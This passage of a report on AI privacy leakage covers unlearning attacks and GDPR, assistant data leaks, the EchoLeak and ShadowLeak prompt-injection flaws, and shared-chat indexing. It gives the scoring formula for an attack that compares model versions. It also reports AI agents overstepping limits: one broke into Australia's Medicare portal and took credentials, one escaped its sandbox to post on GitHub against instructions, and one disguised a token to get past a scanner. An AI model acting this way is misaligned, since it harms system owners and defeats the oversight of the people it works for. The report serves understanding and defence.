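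*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui et al., 2026) describes SISA, a form of retraining that takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their outputs. If her post is in one shard out of twenty, only that shard's model needs retraining. But a phone number with forty copies could turn up in nearly every shard unless the developer had grouped the copies beforehand. Each of the twenty models also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would probably make them much weaker language models.

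Retraining is far more practical when the personal data was added late in training. Many organisations take a finished general model and train it further on their own documents, which is called fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on patients' notes and one patient objects, it can go back to the general model and repeat only the fine-tuning, without her notes. This works only if the hospital kept the notes and knows which are hers.

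### Comparing the old model with the new one

Retraining a model without the personal data works well against someone who can use only the new model. But someone who can also use the old one can compare the two, and if the developer changed nothing else, the systematic differences come from the removed data.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this into an attack on language models. Suppose an attacker knows the beginning of the hospital patient's record and wants her diagnosis. The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 40% and "epilepsy" 30%, so on its own it points to the wrong answer. The new model gives asthma 38% and epilepsy 5%. Asthma has hardly changed, because plenty of other patients have it. Epilepsy has dropped sharply, which suggests that her record was what made it probable. The attack gives each candidate token the score

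log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities from the two models and w sets how much weight the change receives. With w = 2, ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the square of the old probability divided by the new one. Epilepsy gets 0.30² ÷ 0.05 = 1.8 and asthma gets 0.40² ÷ 0.38 = 0.42, so the attacker picks epilepsy. The attack skips tokens that the old model considered extremely improbable, because a tiny change in a tiny probability could otherwise win.

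Wu and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned each model on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 10% of the data. The attacker received the start of each removed passage, or a question for the author biographies, and had to produce the rest word for word.

| Removed text | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
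|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The column for the new model shows that retraining works, since hardly any of the removed text can be extracted. The last column shows how the removal helps an attacker who kept the old model. With Phi-1.5, the removal roughly doubled or tripled the attacker's success rate in most cases. With Llama 2 on news articles, the old model alone had already disclosed most of what the attacker could get. In a further test on medical notes about invented patients, where the attacker might know a name, a date of birth or the date of a visit, the success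 rate rose from 14% to 21%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that unlearning may increase the risk of privacy leaks. Their results support this for people who have both the original and the retrained model, but retraining reduced the risk almost to nothing for everyone else. The experiments removed fine-tuning data, and the models had trained on each text two or three times. The results may not apply to a web page that a large model trained on once among trillions of tokens.

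To test whether other changes would obscure the comparison, Wu and colleagues added unrelated text during the retraining, up to ten times as much as they had removed. The attack became only slightly less successful. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better, but enough noise to cancel most of the attacker's advantage left the model barely better than it had been before fine-tuning.

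### What the comparison reveals about other people

A deletion can also expose people who never asked for one. Xue and colleagues consider an attacker who has his own data deleted, then compares the model before and after to find out whose data is still in it. This is a membership inference attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on an addiction clinic's files, the fact that a man's file was among them is itself private.

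When the developer removes some pictures and retrains the network, its confidence changes less for pictures that stayed in the training set than for pictures it never trained on. It has memorised the pictures that stayed, but it now has fewer examples from which to generalise to the others. The attack exploits this difference. The attacker first trains his own imitation models and deletes data from them to learn how confidence changes for each group. He then subtracts the real network's old confidence about a picture from its new confidence and checks which group the result resembles.

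Xue and colleagues deleted 5% of the training data and tested the attack on 1,000 images, half from the remaining training data and half new to the network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 69% to 86% of the time using confidence scores from one model, and 82% to 94% using scores from both models. Fu and colleagues sorted examples into three groups (removed, remaining and never seen) with 95.6% accuracy in one test on images. They also tested one language model.

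Fu and colleagues also report that retraining makes the remaining data easier to identify even without the old model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an existing attack recognised 80% of the remaining pictures before the removal and 91% after it. This figure covers only pictures that were in the training set, so an attack that simply labelled more pictures as training data would also score higher. Xue and colleagues, who used the same photographs and the same type of network, counted both missed training pictures and false matches, and found a rise from 84.2% to 85.8% for an attacker with one model. The attacks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the new model alone probably adds little risk.

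### How often an attacker has both versions

Researchers disagree about how realistic it is for outsiders to compare a model before and after deletion. Zheng and colleagues say that the new model normally overwrites the old one, so outsiders can rarely query both. But Xue and colleagues say that people who ask for deletion need access to both versions to check that it happened.

For a commercial chatbot, Zheng and colleagues seem closer to the truth. A customer doesn't need the old version to check that the new one no longer gives out her address. An attacker can use saved outputs instead of the old model, but in the attack by Wu and colleagues, those outputs must include the probabilities of the candidate tokens for the passages he wants. He must therefore have targeted the same person before the developer removed her data. The membership attack by Xue and colleagues is even harder to carry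 out on a large chatbot. The attacker has to know roughly what data and training methods the developer used, and for each image test, Xue and colleagues trained four imitation models and sixteen altered versions of each. Few people could do that with models similar to a commercial language model.

An attacker who settles for less information doesn't need the old model. Zheng and colleagues used only the new model to identify which entire category a developer had removed from an image classifier. In a face recognition system, where each category may be one person, this could reveal who had asked to be removed.

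### Models that anyone can download

With open-weight models, an attacker can easily have both versions. Wu and colleagues point out that people often save earlier versions of such models, for instance because they have fine-tuned them. If the developer then publishes a version without the woman's address, anyone who kept the earlier one needs only the start of her post to make the comparison, and may be able to guess it.

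Publishing the corrected version protects her from people who download the model afterwards, but it also helps people who saved the old version find out what changed. Publishing is probably still right in most cases, because new users will usually outnumber people who would compare the two versions, and because the old model may already reveal the address without a comparison. But the developer would be unwise to announce whose data the new version leaves out. Building the corrected version from a different general model might also help, since Wu and colleagues tested only pairs that began from the same one.

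The quicker remedies, output filters and approximate unlearning, do even less here. A user can run the model without the filter, and anyone who installs an approximately unlearned version can train it further, after which it may output the address again.

### Does the law count weights as personal data?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation has processed it unlawfully. If a model's weights contain the woman's personal data, she may be able to demand more than a filter.

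The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even though weights are mathematical objects and may look nothing like the original text. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data, either directly from the weights or through queries, is insignificant by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The chance must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. A developer could hardly claim that the risk was insignificant for the owners of the most frequently repeated Enron email addresses.

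The answer can depend on who has access to the model. The EDPB says that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways, and one that only a company's employees can use. It adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, a developer who tested only the retrained model would have found almost nothing.

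If a developer has broken the law, regulators can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the erasure of part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would fix the violation, what is technically and financially feasible, and how much personal data is involved. For one address in a large general model, a regulator would probably choose a milder measure than erasing the model.

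Stout (2026) argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* that models should not be treated as stores of personal data. A database has a row for each person, whereas a model's weights encode probabilities of word sequences. He considers memorisation rare. When testers give recent large models a snippet of training text, the models continue it word for word in about 1% to 4% of cases, and the text is mostly repetitive or widely copied. He also finds that American privacy statutes generally penalise disclosure or misuse. The federal health privacy law, for instance, covers hospitals and insurers but not a company that trains a general model on web pages. He thinks rules that treat models as databases would burden useful systems and do little for privacy.

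Stout is right that there is no row to delete, which is much of why removal is so difficult. But information can be in a file without being arranged in rows. A compressed spreadsheet looks like gibberish until someone opens it with the right program, but it still contains the names. The EDPB makes a similar point about data that only a machine can read. Stout allows for this when he discusses California, where he thinks weights fall outside the privacy statute "absent reasonable linkability or output-stage disclosure". If a model reliably gives a woman's address in response to her name, the link is there. He argues from American law and sets aside whether the training was lawful, so he doesn't say how a court should read Article 17.

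Both sides doubt current unlearning methods. Stout calls unlearning "technically immature", and the EDPB refers cautiously to techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". In practice, they differ over whether a filter is enough. A filter that reliably keeps her address out of the chatbot's answers solves the legal problem if only disclosure matters, but if the weights matter too, it is enough only while nobody else is likely to gain access to them.

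For a chatbot on the developer's own servers, the two views will often lead to the same result. They lead to different results for open-weight models, which anyone can examine directly, because the stricter view gives her a stronger claim against the developer. But if a regulator ordered the developer to erase the model, the copies on other people's computers would still work, and the regulator would have to find out who had them.

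## How do AI assistants show confidential information to the wrong people?

An AI assistant can disclose a document that was never in its model's training data. When a company connects the model to its customer records or email, software finds text relevant to each question and adds it to the model's input. This text doesn't enter the model's weights, so unlearning and retraining can't remove it. Whether confidential information reaches the wrong person depends on whose text the software fetches, who is asking, and where the answer goes.

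Most of these faults are in ordinary software, which engineers can usually repair much faster than they can remove an address from a model's weights. Finding out who saw the data is often harder, because the company that had the fault also holds the logs.

### Mixed-up users

A chat service handles requests from thousands of people at once on shared machines and has to track which request belongs to whom. If it mixes them up, it can send one customer's data to another, even though neither did anything unusual.

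In March 2023, ChatGPT showed confidential information to the wrong people. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to the software that connected its server to a cache, a fast temporary store that saves the server from looking everything up in the main database. The server sent requests to the cache over a shared pool of connections and collected the replies in order. If it cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it.

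Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data, and the user got an error. But sometimes it was the type the server expected, so the server accepted it as valid. A request for one subscriber's billing details could then return another subscriber's. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server that accidentally caused far more cancellations. The company took ChatGPT offline later that day.

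Some users saw the titles of another person's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI also found that the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. might have been visible to someone else. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

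The 1.2% are people whose details might have been visible. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a confirmation email sent to the wrong person, or by looking at their own subscription page at the wrong moment. OpenAI believes that the number of people whose data someone saw was "extremely low", but gives no figure. That is plausible, since few subscribers would do either on a given morning. OpenAI also says that this could have happened before 20 March, though it had confirmed no instances.

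OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check may be more useful than the fix because it should also catch other bugs that mix up users. Neither change affected the emails already sent to the wrong people. A web page showing a stranger's address disappears when the user closes it, unless he took a screenshot, but an email stays in his inbox until he deletes it. OpenAI told the affected subscribers that their details might have been exposed. They could replace their payment cards but could not easily change their home addresses.

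### Permissions and labels

Many workplace assistants use retrieval, meaning they search the company's files before answering and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. An employee who asks when the office closes for Christmas then gets the date from the company's memo. But the same search could also find a confidential plan to make half the office redundant.

The main defence is to let the assistant search only the documents that the person asking has permission to open. The company's systems record who may open each document, and the software has to check these permissions before the model receives any text. If the redundancy plan is already in the prompt, telling the model to keep it secret is weak protection, as the tests of the Swiss model Apertus showed.

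An assistant that checks permissions can still reveal confidential information if someone set those permissions incorrectly. Suppose a manager accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. An employee now asks the assistant what senior engineers earn. It finds the spreadsheet in seconds, confirms that she has permission to open it, and shows her the salaries.

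Companies can reduce this risk by marking documents and emails with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", and setting rules for each label. In Microsoft 365, a data loss prevention policy can stop Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from using labelled emails even when the person asking is allowed to read them. The policy is separate from the permissions that control who can open an email, so one can fail while the other still works.

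Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a policy. The author asked Copilot Chat about "Project Bunny", an invented project mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. (Even that reply confirms that the email exists, which is harmless if the person asking can open it anyway.)

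By the time of that test, Microsoft had fixed a fault that made the policy fail for some emails. Microsoft first detected the fault on 21 January 2026 and tracked it as CW1226324, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. A coding error let Copilot Chat read and summarise labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Inboxes were unaffected, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent replies often quote the incoming messages. Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February and was still doing so on 10 February. The Office365ITPros writer learned of the fault only from a reader's comment, although it had affected his own organisation.

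Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* reports Microsoft's statement that the fault involved emails a user had written, and that it "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If so, a lawyer who asked Copilot about a merger might have got a summary of her own draft, but her colleagues would not have. The bug, tracked as CW1226324, would then be a poor example of confidential information reaching the wrong person. It better illustrates a safeguard failing, since it went on for about two weeks before repair began, while customers reasonably assumed that the safeguard was working.

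Microsoft's statement doesn't rule out disclosure to the wrong recipient. A law firm may label emails because it has promised a client that no AI system will process them, and in that case Copilot itself was the wrong recipient, whoever asked the question. "Authorized" also means only that the permissions allowed access. Microsoft could truthfully issue the same statement if a similar fault affected labelled files in shared folders and Copilot showed the salary spreadsheet to the whole company.

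The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* quotes Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business AWS, who thinks most executives believe a label satisfies their duty of care. He says a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". AWS competes with Microsoft, but he is right about the labels. Microsoft says the permissions still worked after this code push.

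### Instructions hidden in a document

Permissions don't help much when an attacker can give instructions to an assistant that is working for someone else. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one long sequence of tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey and which it should only read. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email or web page and wait for the assistant to read them, a technique called prompt injection. To steal data this way, the attacker also needs the assistant to have access to private files and some way to send information out.

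EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security made public on 11 June 2025, let an attacker obtain confidential material by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of her questions, the instructions could make it look up confidential material in her other files and include it in a web request that the attacker could observe. She didn't need to click on anything. Permission checks didn't prevent this because Copilot was working on her behalf and she was entitled to the files. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the attack also got past Microsoft's filter for detecting such instructions and several other defences.

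Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Those scores describe what an attacker could do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. The only known disclosures are those the researchers arranged.

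A related flaw, called ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web at length and that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. A hidden instruction in an email could make the tool send the user's private messages to an attacker's website. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either, but that doesn't prove that nobody exploited the flaw. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the victim's browser or her employer's monitoring. An employer that found nothing in its own records would have little evidence that no messages had leaked.

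Fixing one such flaw doesn't teach a model to distinguish the text it reads from the instructions it should follow. Another attacker may find different wording or another way to extract the data. Developers can therefore protect data better by limiting what an assistant can access and where it can send information, which reduces the possible harm when someone does fool the model.

### Agents that get in where they shouldn't

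An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Like other assistants, it can give out information that somebody entrusted to it, but it can also break into a system and take information that nobody gave it. Gaining access to information is different from passing it on. If an agent reads a confidential file and only the company that runs the agent sees its records, the file has reached one wrong recipient, but if the agent then posts the file on a public website, it may reach thousands.

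In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The agent was an experimental model for internal use, without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and expected it to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

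The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to a later OpenAI statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It also wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. Aggregate statistics give totals for large groups, so the agent probably learned nothing about any particular patient. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

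None of these accounts describes the agent passing the material to anyone outside OpenAI. That limits the harm, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, would have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no copies of the files remained.

The credentials are different because the agency can usually revoke passwords and access keys if it knows an outsider has seen them. OpenAI told Services Australia in its first email, on 10 September, that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". But according to the public statement on 28 September, the model had retrieved credentials. Anyone who relied on the email would have had no particular reason to change them. The agency's security staff may have changed them anyway as a precaution, since they began strengthening the system within days.

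OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but took another four weeks to notify Services Australia. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, nearly three months after the agent had used it. Most of the delay was unrelated to the difficulty of the repair. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

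At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately. He said "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). I think most security teams would agree, provided the notice makes clear what nobody has checked yet. An early warning that wrongly rules out stolen credentials could be worse than one that doesn't mention them.

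OpenAI's review also found activity at other Australian agencies, but not all of it disclosed confidential information. The material its agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already, although they also tried to get past access controls there. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and configuration details from a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the system's owners had meant to be accessible.

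### An agent that published its results

In another incident, there is an unusually good record of where the information an OpenAI agent passed on went. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the model's weights. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

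The agent was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked its access to the outside. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one, and submitted its results to the public GitHub page. Nobody had attacked the agent, but as with prompt injection, it followed instructions it had come across in its work over those of the people it was working for.

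OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive record-breaking entries, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the submission. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same contest. Claude found the submission and built on it. Closing the submission did not take the information back from OpenAI's human competitors or from the rival developer's AI model.

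The case is limited as evidence because closing a submission on GitHub normally leaves it readable. Some of the later contestants may have found it after OpenAI acted, and deleting it completely might have kept them from seeing it. The information was also harmless, and the other contestants benefited from it. But that is probably why the copying is so well documented, since people in such a contest acknowledge whose idea they are using, while someone who copied a patient's file from a public page would be unlikely to cite it.

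OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. In another, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the token. Checks on individual actions can miss this behaviour because each step may look acceptable by itself. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the agent. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. If such a monitor had stopped the agent during the hour it spent looking for a way out, the agent would not have posted anything on GitHub.

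### A flaw that OpenAI fixed first

The security company Parameter found a serious flaw in ChatGPT that let attackers use a shared conversation to reach a user's private data. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) explains that a logged-in user who opened the link to the conversation could unknowingly run the attacker's code in her browser. The code could read her private conversations, including ones she had never shared, send them to another server, and take actions from her account. The flaw was fixed in October 2026, and no one is known to have been harmed by it before then.

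The flaw was in the web page's component for handling mathematical formulas, which accepted messages without properly checking where they came from. The language model played no part. menow.fr's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* stresses that the danger lay in opening someone else's link. A user could have been at risk without ever sharing a conversation, unlike the people whose shared chats turned up in search engines.

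Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority on 21 October, and blocked the attack on 26 October. Parameter published its findings two days later. РБК-Украина's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку* notes that users didn't have to install anything because the repair was on OpenAI's servers. Parameter had tested the attack only between its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users.

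This is good evidence that a fix can help even when private information is at stake. If nobody had exploited the flaw, then OpenAI's fix, which took eight days, came soon enough to prevent all of the harm. The company had that chance because the people who found the flaw told OpenAI and kept quiet until it was safe to discuss. OpenAI paid them $5,000, though a criminal might have made more from the flaw. The software developer Simon Willison thought the payment might be low given what the flaw could have exposed.

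It is unclear whether anyone else found the flaw before the report. The flaw must have existed for some time before 18 October, and Parameter, as an outside company, presumably couldn't search OpenAI's logs for earlier attacks. OpenAI would be much better placed to know whether there were any.

### Files left open on a server

Many stories about AI leaks are about exposed storage, where no assistant disclosed anything. 302.ai gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. It kept 17.6 million files in online storage that anyone could open without a password, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. Cybernews' researchers found the files in early August 2026, and the company closed the storage about a month later, as TechRadar's *Security breach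 at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports. Nobody has shown that anyone else copied the files, but it's unclear how long they had been open before August.

A badly configured database caused a similar failure at Chat & Ask AI, an app that lets people talk to several companies' models. The researcher who found it told reporters that he could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that some users had asked about suicide.

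Whether a chatbot or a database exposed their messages matters little to those users, but it greatly affects the remedy. Better training, an output filter or a newer model would not have protected them, but a correct password setting on the storage would have protected everyone. The distinction also matters when counting how often AI assistants leak. The language model wasn't at fault in ChatGPT's 2023 incident either, but the running service did deliver one customer's details to another. At 302.ai and Chat & Ask AI, a stranger could read the files without using the assistant. If a count combines both kinds of failure, the 300 million messages from a single database will far outnumber the handful of people who may have seen a stranger's billing address.

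## What can still be done once private information is out?

People whose private information gets out can sometimes make it useless, for example by changing a leaked password. Otherwise they can try to have copies deleted or make them harder to find, but both usually work only in part. The best-documented attempt to take private information back began in July 2025, when ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google's search results. OpenAI responded within about a day, and Google soon dropped many of the conversations. But other people had copied tens of thousands of them, and a year later researchers could still download a large collection of such chats.

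### The shared ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT conversations are private by default, but a user can create a link that lets anyone who has it read a copy. Every chat in this incident came from a link a user had chosen to create. OpenAI says users also had to tick a box before search engines could list the chat. PC Gamer points out that people may have mistaken the box for terms of service, or for something they had to accept so that a friend could open the link. Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI at first considered the box's label "sufficiently clear".

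Fast Company, a business magazine, reported on 30 July that thousands of these chats were appearing in Google search results. On 31 July OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option. He expected the change to reach all users by the next morning and said OpenAI was working to remove the listed chats from search engines.

Published counts of how many chats Google had listed range from 4,500 to about 100,000. The lowest comes from Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*. The investigative newsletter Digital Digging says in *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) that nearly 50,000 were gone from Google's index after OpenAI acted. Cox (2025) reports in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* that an anonymous researcher had copied nearly 100,000 listed chats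 by 5 August. Cox's figure is probably the best, because the researcher gave Cox's publication, 404 Media, access to the dataset and OpenAI did not dispute the number.

The dataset included what looked like confidential contracts, as well as a draft message to an ex-girlfriend. Shared links don't show the user's name, but many people had typed in names and other details that could identify them. The chats Cox describes were also still available on ChatGPT's own website. OpenAI had changed what search engines could find without switching off the links, presumably because many users still wanted friends to be able to open them.

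The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, also had copies. Its Wayback Machine saves public web pages so that people can read them after the originals change or disappear. Digital Digging found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations there. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reported the finding but described the chats as accessible through internet searches, which isn't quite right. Digital Digging had said that Google no longer showed them and that a reader needed the archive's link.

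Others then looked for chats from more companies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* gives one count for the Internet Archive. In julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025), a researcher, who may be the person behind the 404 Media story, reports 143,142 retrievable links from six chatbots. Adding these numbers would count many chats two or three times, because both wider counts include ChatGPT and come from the same archive as the 110,000, and some of the chats that Google listed were probably in the archive too. The evidence supports a total of somewhat more than 100,000 copied ChatGPT conversations, but not several hundred thousand.

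OpenAI could have asked the Wayback Machine to remove the archived copies of shared chats. Its director, Mark Graham, told Digital Digging that the archive would "probably honor" a request to exclude all of them, but that OpenAI had not made one. A blanket request would also have removed conversations that people were happy to see preserved. OpenAI did not reply to Digital Digging, so its reasons for not asking are unknown.

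It is also unclear whether the archive has since removed the chats, but others have used its copies. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* summarises a Washington Post analysis of shared chats that the archive had preserved. *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share* (Hakan, 2025), a reporter's newsletter from December 2025, describes work with about 15,000 such pages. Hakan noticed internet addresses in the pages' code and worried that they might identify the users. He and a colleague tested this and found that each page recorded the viewer's address, so the addresses in the archived copies almost certainly belonged to the archive's own machines.

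Even if the Wayback Machine deleted everything, a public research dataset would remain. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues built *ShareChat* (2025) by using the archive to find links, then having a program open each page and save the conversation. They collected 142,808 chats from five services, including 102,740 from ChatGPT, and are still adding more. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that a version filtered by language still held 94,086 ChatGPT conversations on 1 August 2026, a year after OpenAI's change was due to reach its last users.

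This copy is much less dangerous than a raw one. Yan and colleagues took only pages that anyone could open. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses, then checked the results with a language model and by hand. They also forbid anyone who downloads the data from trying to identify people. The dataset shows how copies multiply without anyone behaving badly, since each new holder had a defensible reason for making one.

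Public web pages are unusually hard to recall because programs constantly copy them. An insurer that emails one customer's file to one stranger has a far better chance of getting it back. But the ChatGPT case is also unusual because outsiders could count the copies at all. These figures would not include any copies a criminal had quietly downloaded.

### The same failure at Grok and Claude

A larger incident followed OpenAI's a few weeks later. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nolan notes that they included medical questions, business details and at least one password. Grok's users had created the links too, but the service had not warned them that the chats could become public. Forbes contacted two of them, and neither had known.

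In July 2026, Reddit users found a way to list shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, through Google. This had happened on a small scale in 2025, when Google listed just under 600 Claude chats, according to Business Standard. The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* explains that this time the chats vanished quickly from Google but stayed longer on the search engines Bing and Brave. WIRED got about 612 results from Bing after the same search had stopped working on Google. People could also find documents and small apps that users had made with Claude, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). Anyone who had saved the original links could still open many of the chats, as Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*.

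TechSpot notes that Claude told users "anyone with the link" could read a shared chat, without clearly warning them about search engines. Anthropic said that nobody could guess or discover the links "unless people choose to share them themselves", which describes how the links worked but leaves out what users understood. Ravindra Baviskar of the security company Sophos told Business Standard that the exposure was "a design and default settings failure, not user error". Safer defaults would have prevented most of it.

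The argument that users chose to share also doesn't apply to other people whose details were in the chats. According to Search Engine Journal, TechCrunch reporters found files with the names and phone numbers of primary school children. The children had not created a link or ticked a box, and probably no one asked their parents.

### Why blocked pages still appear in search results

Search engines crawl the web, using a program to fetch pages, and then index it, choosing which addresses to list. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch certain pages. To keep a page out of the listings, however, the site must send a noindex instruction with the page.

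A page can still appear in search results even if its site uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to open it. If someone posts the link on a forum, Google can find the address there and list it without opening the page, and anyone who clicks on the result sees the whole conversation. Adding a noindex instruction, which tells search engines not to list the page, doesn't help while the robots.txt block is in place. Using both can make things worse than using noindex alone, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page, so it never reads the noindex instruction.

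Anthropic's shared chats seem to have had this problem. WIRED found that the company's robots.txt file had blocked crawlers from them since at least September 2025, and that a sample of the exposed pages had no noindex tag. On 27 July, Search Engine Journal found a noindex instruction in the information the server sends just before the page, but robots.txt was still preventing Google from reading it. Anthropic may have added the instruction after WIRED looked, and Search Engine Journal couldn't tell what Google had received when it first listed the chats.

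Anthropic now tells users on its help page *Public links for shared chats* that every shared chat has a noindex instruction. This should keep the chats out of the major search engines if crawlers can read it. Anthropic also warns that archives and other copying services needn't follow the instruction, and that switching off a link doesn't delete copies other people have made.

### Making the information useless

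Revoking a leaked API key, like changing a password, disables every copy at once, including the ones its owner doesn't know about. An API key is a string of characters that one program sends to another to prove that it may use a service. In some archived chats, the researcher at julian-b.xyz found a token for Replicate, a service that runs AI models, and identifiers for Amazon cloud access keys. The identifiers are harmless without a matching secret, but people often paste the two together.

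Revoking a leaked key doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. A thief who used the key to download a customer database still has the data, and may also have created a second key. The owner should therefore revoke the leaked key first and then check the logs, but she can't do either until she learns of the leak.

Keys to cryptocurrency wallets, which some of the exposed Claude chats reportedly contained, can't be revoked. A wallet's owner has no bank to call, so she has to move the money to a new wallet before somebody else takes it. After a theft, usually nobody can reverse the payment.

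Other kinds of private information vary even more. The costs below are rough, and assume that nobody has misused the information yet.

| Information | Can the person replace it? | What replacing it costs | How long it stays harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
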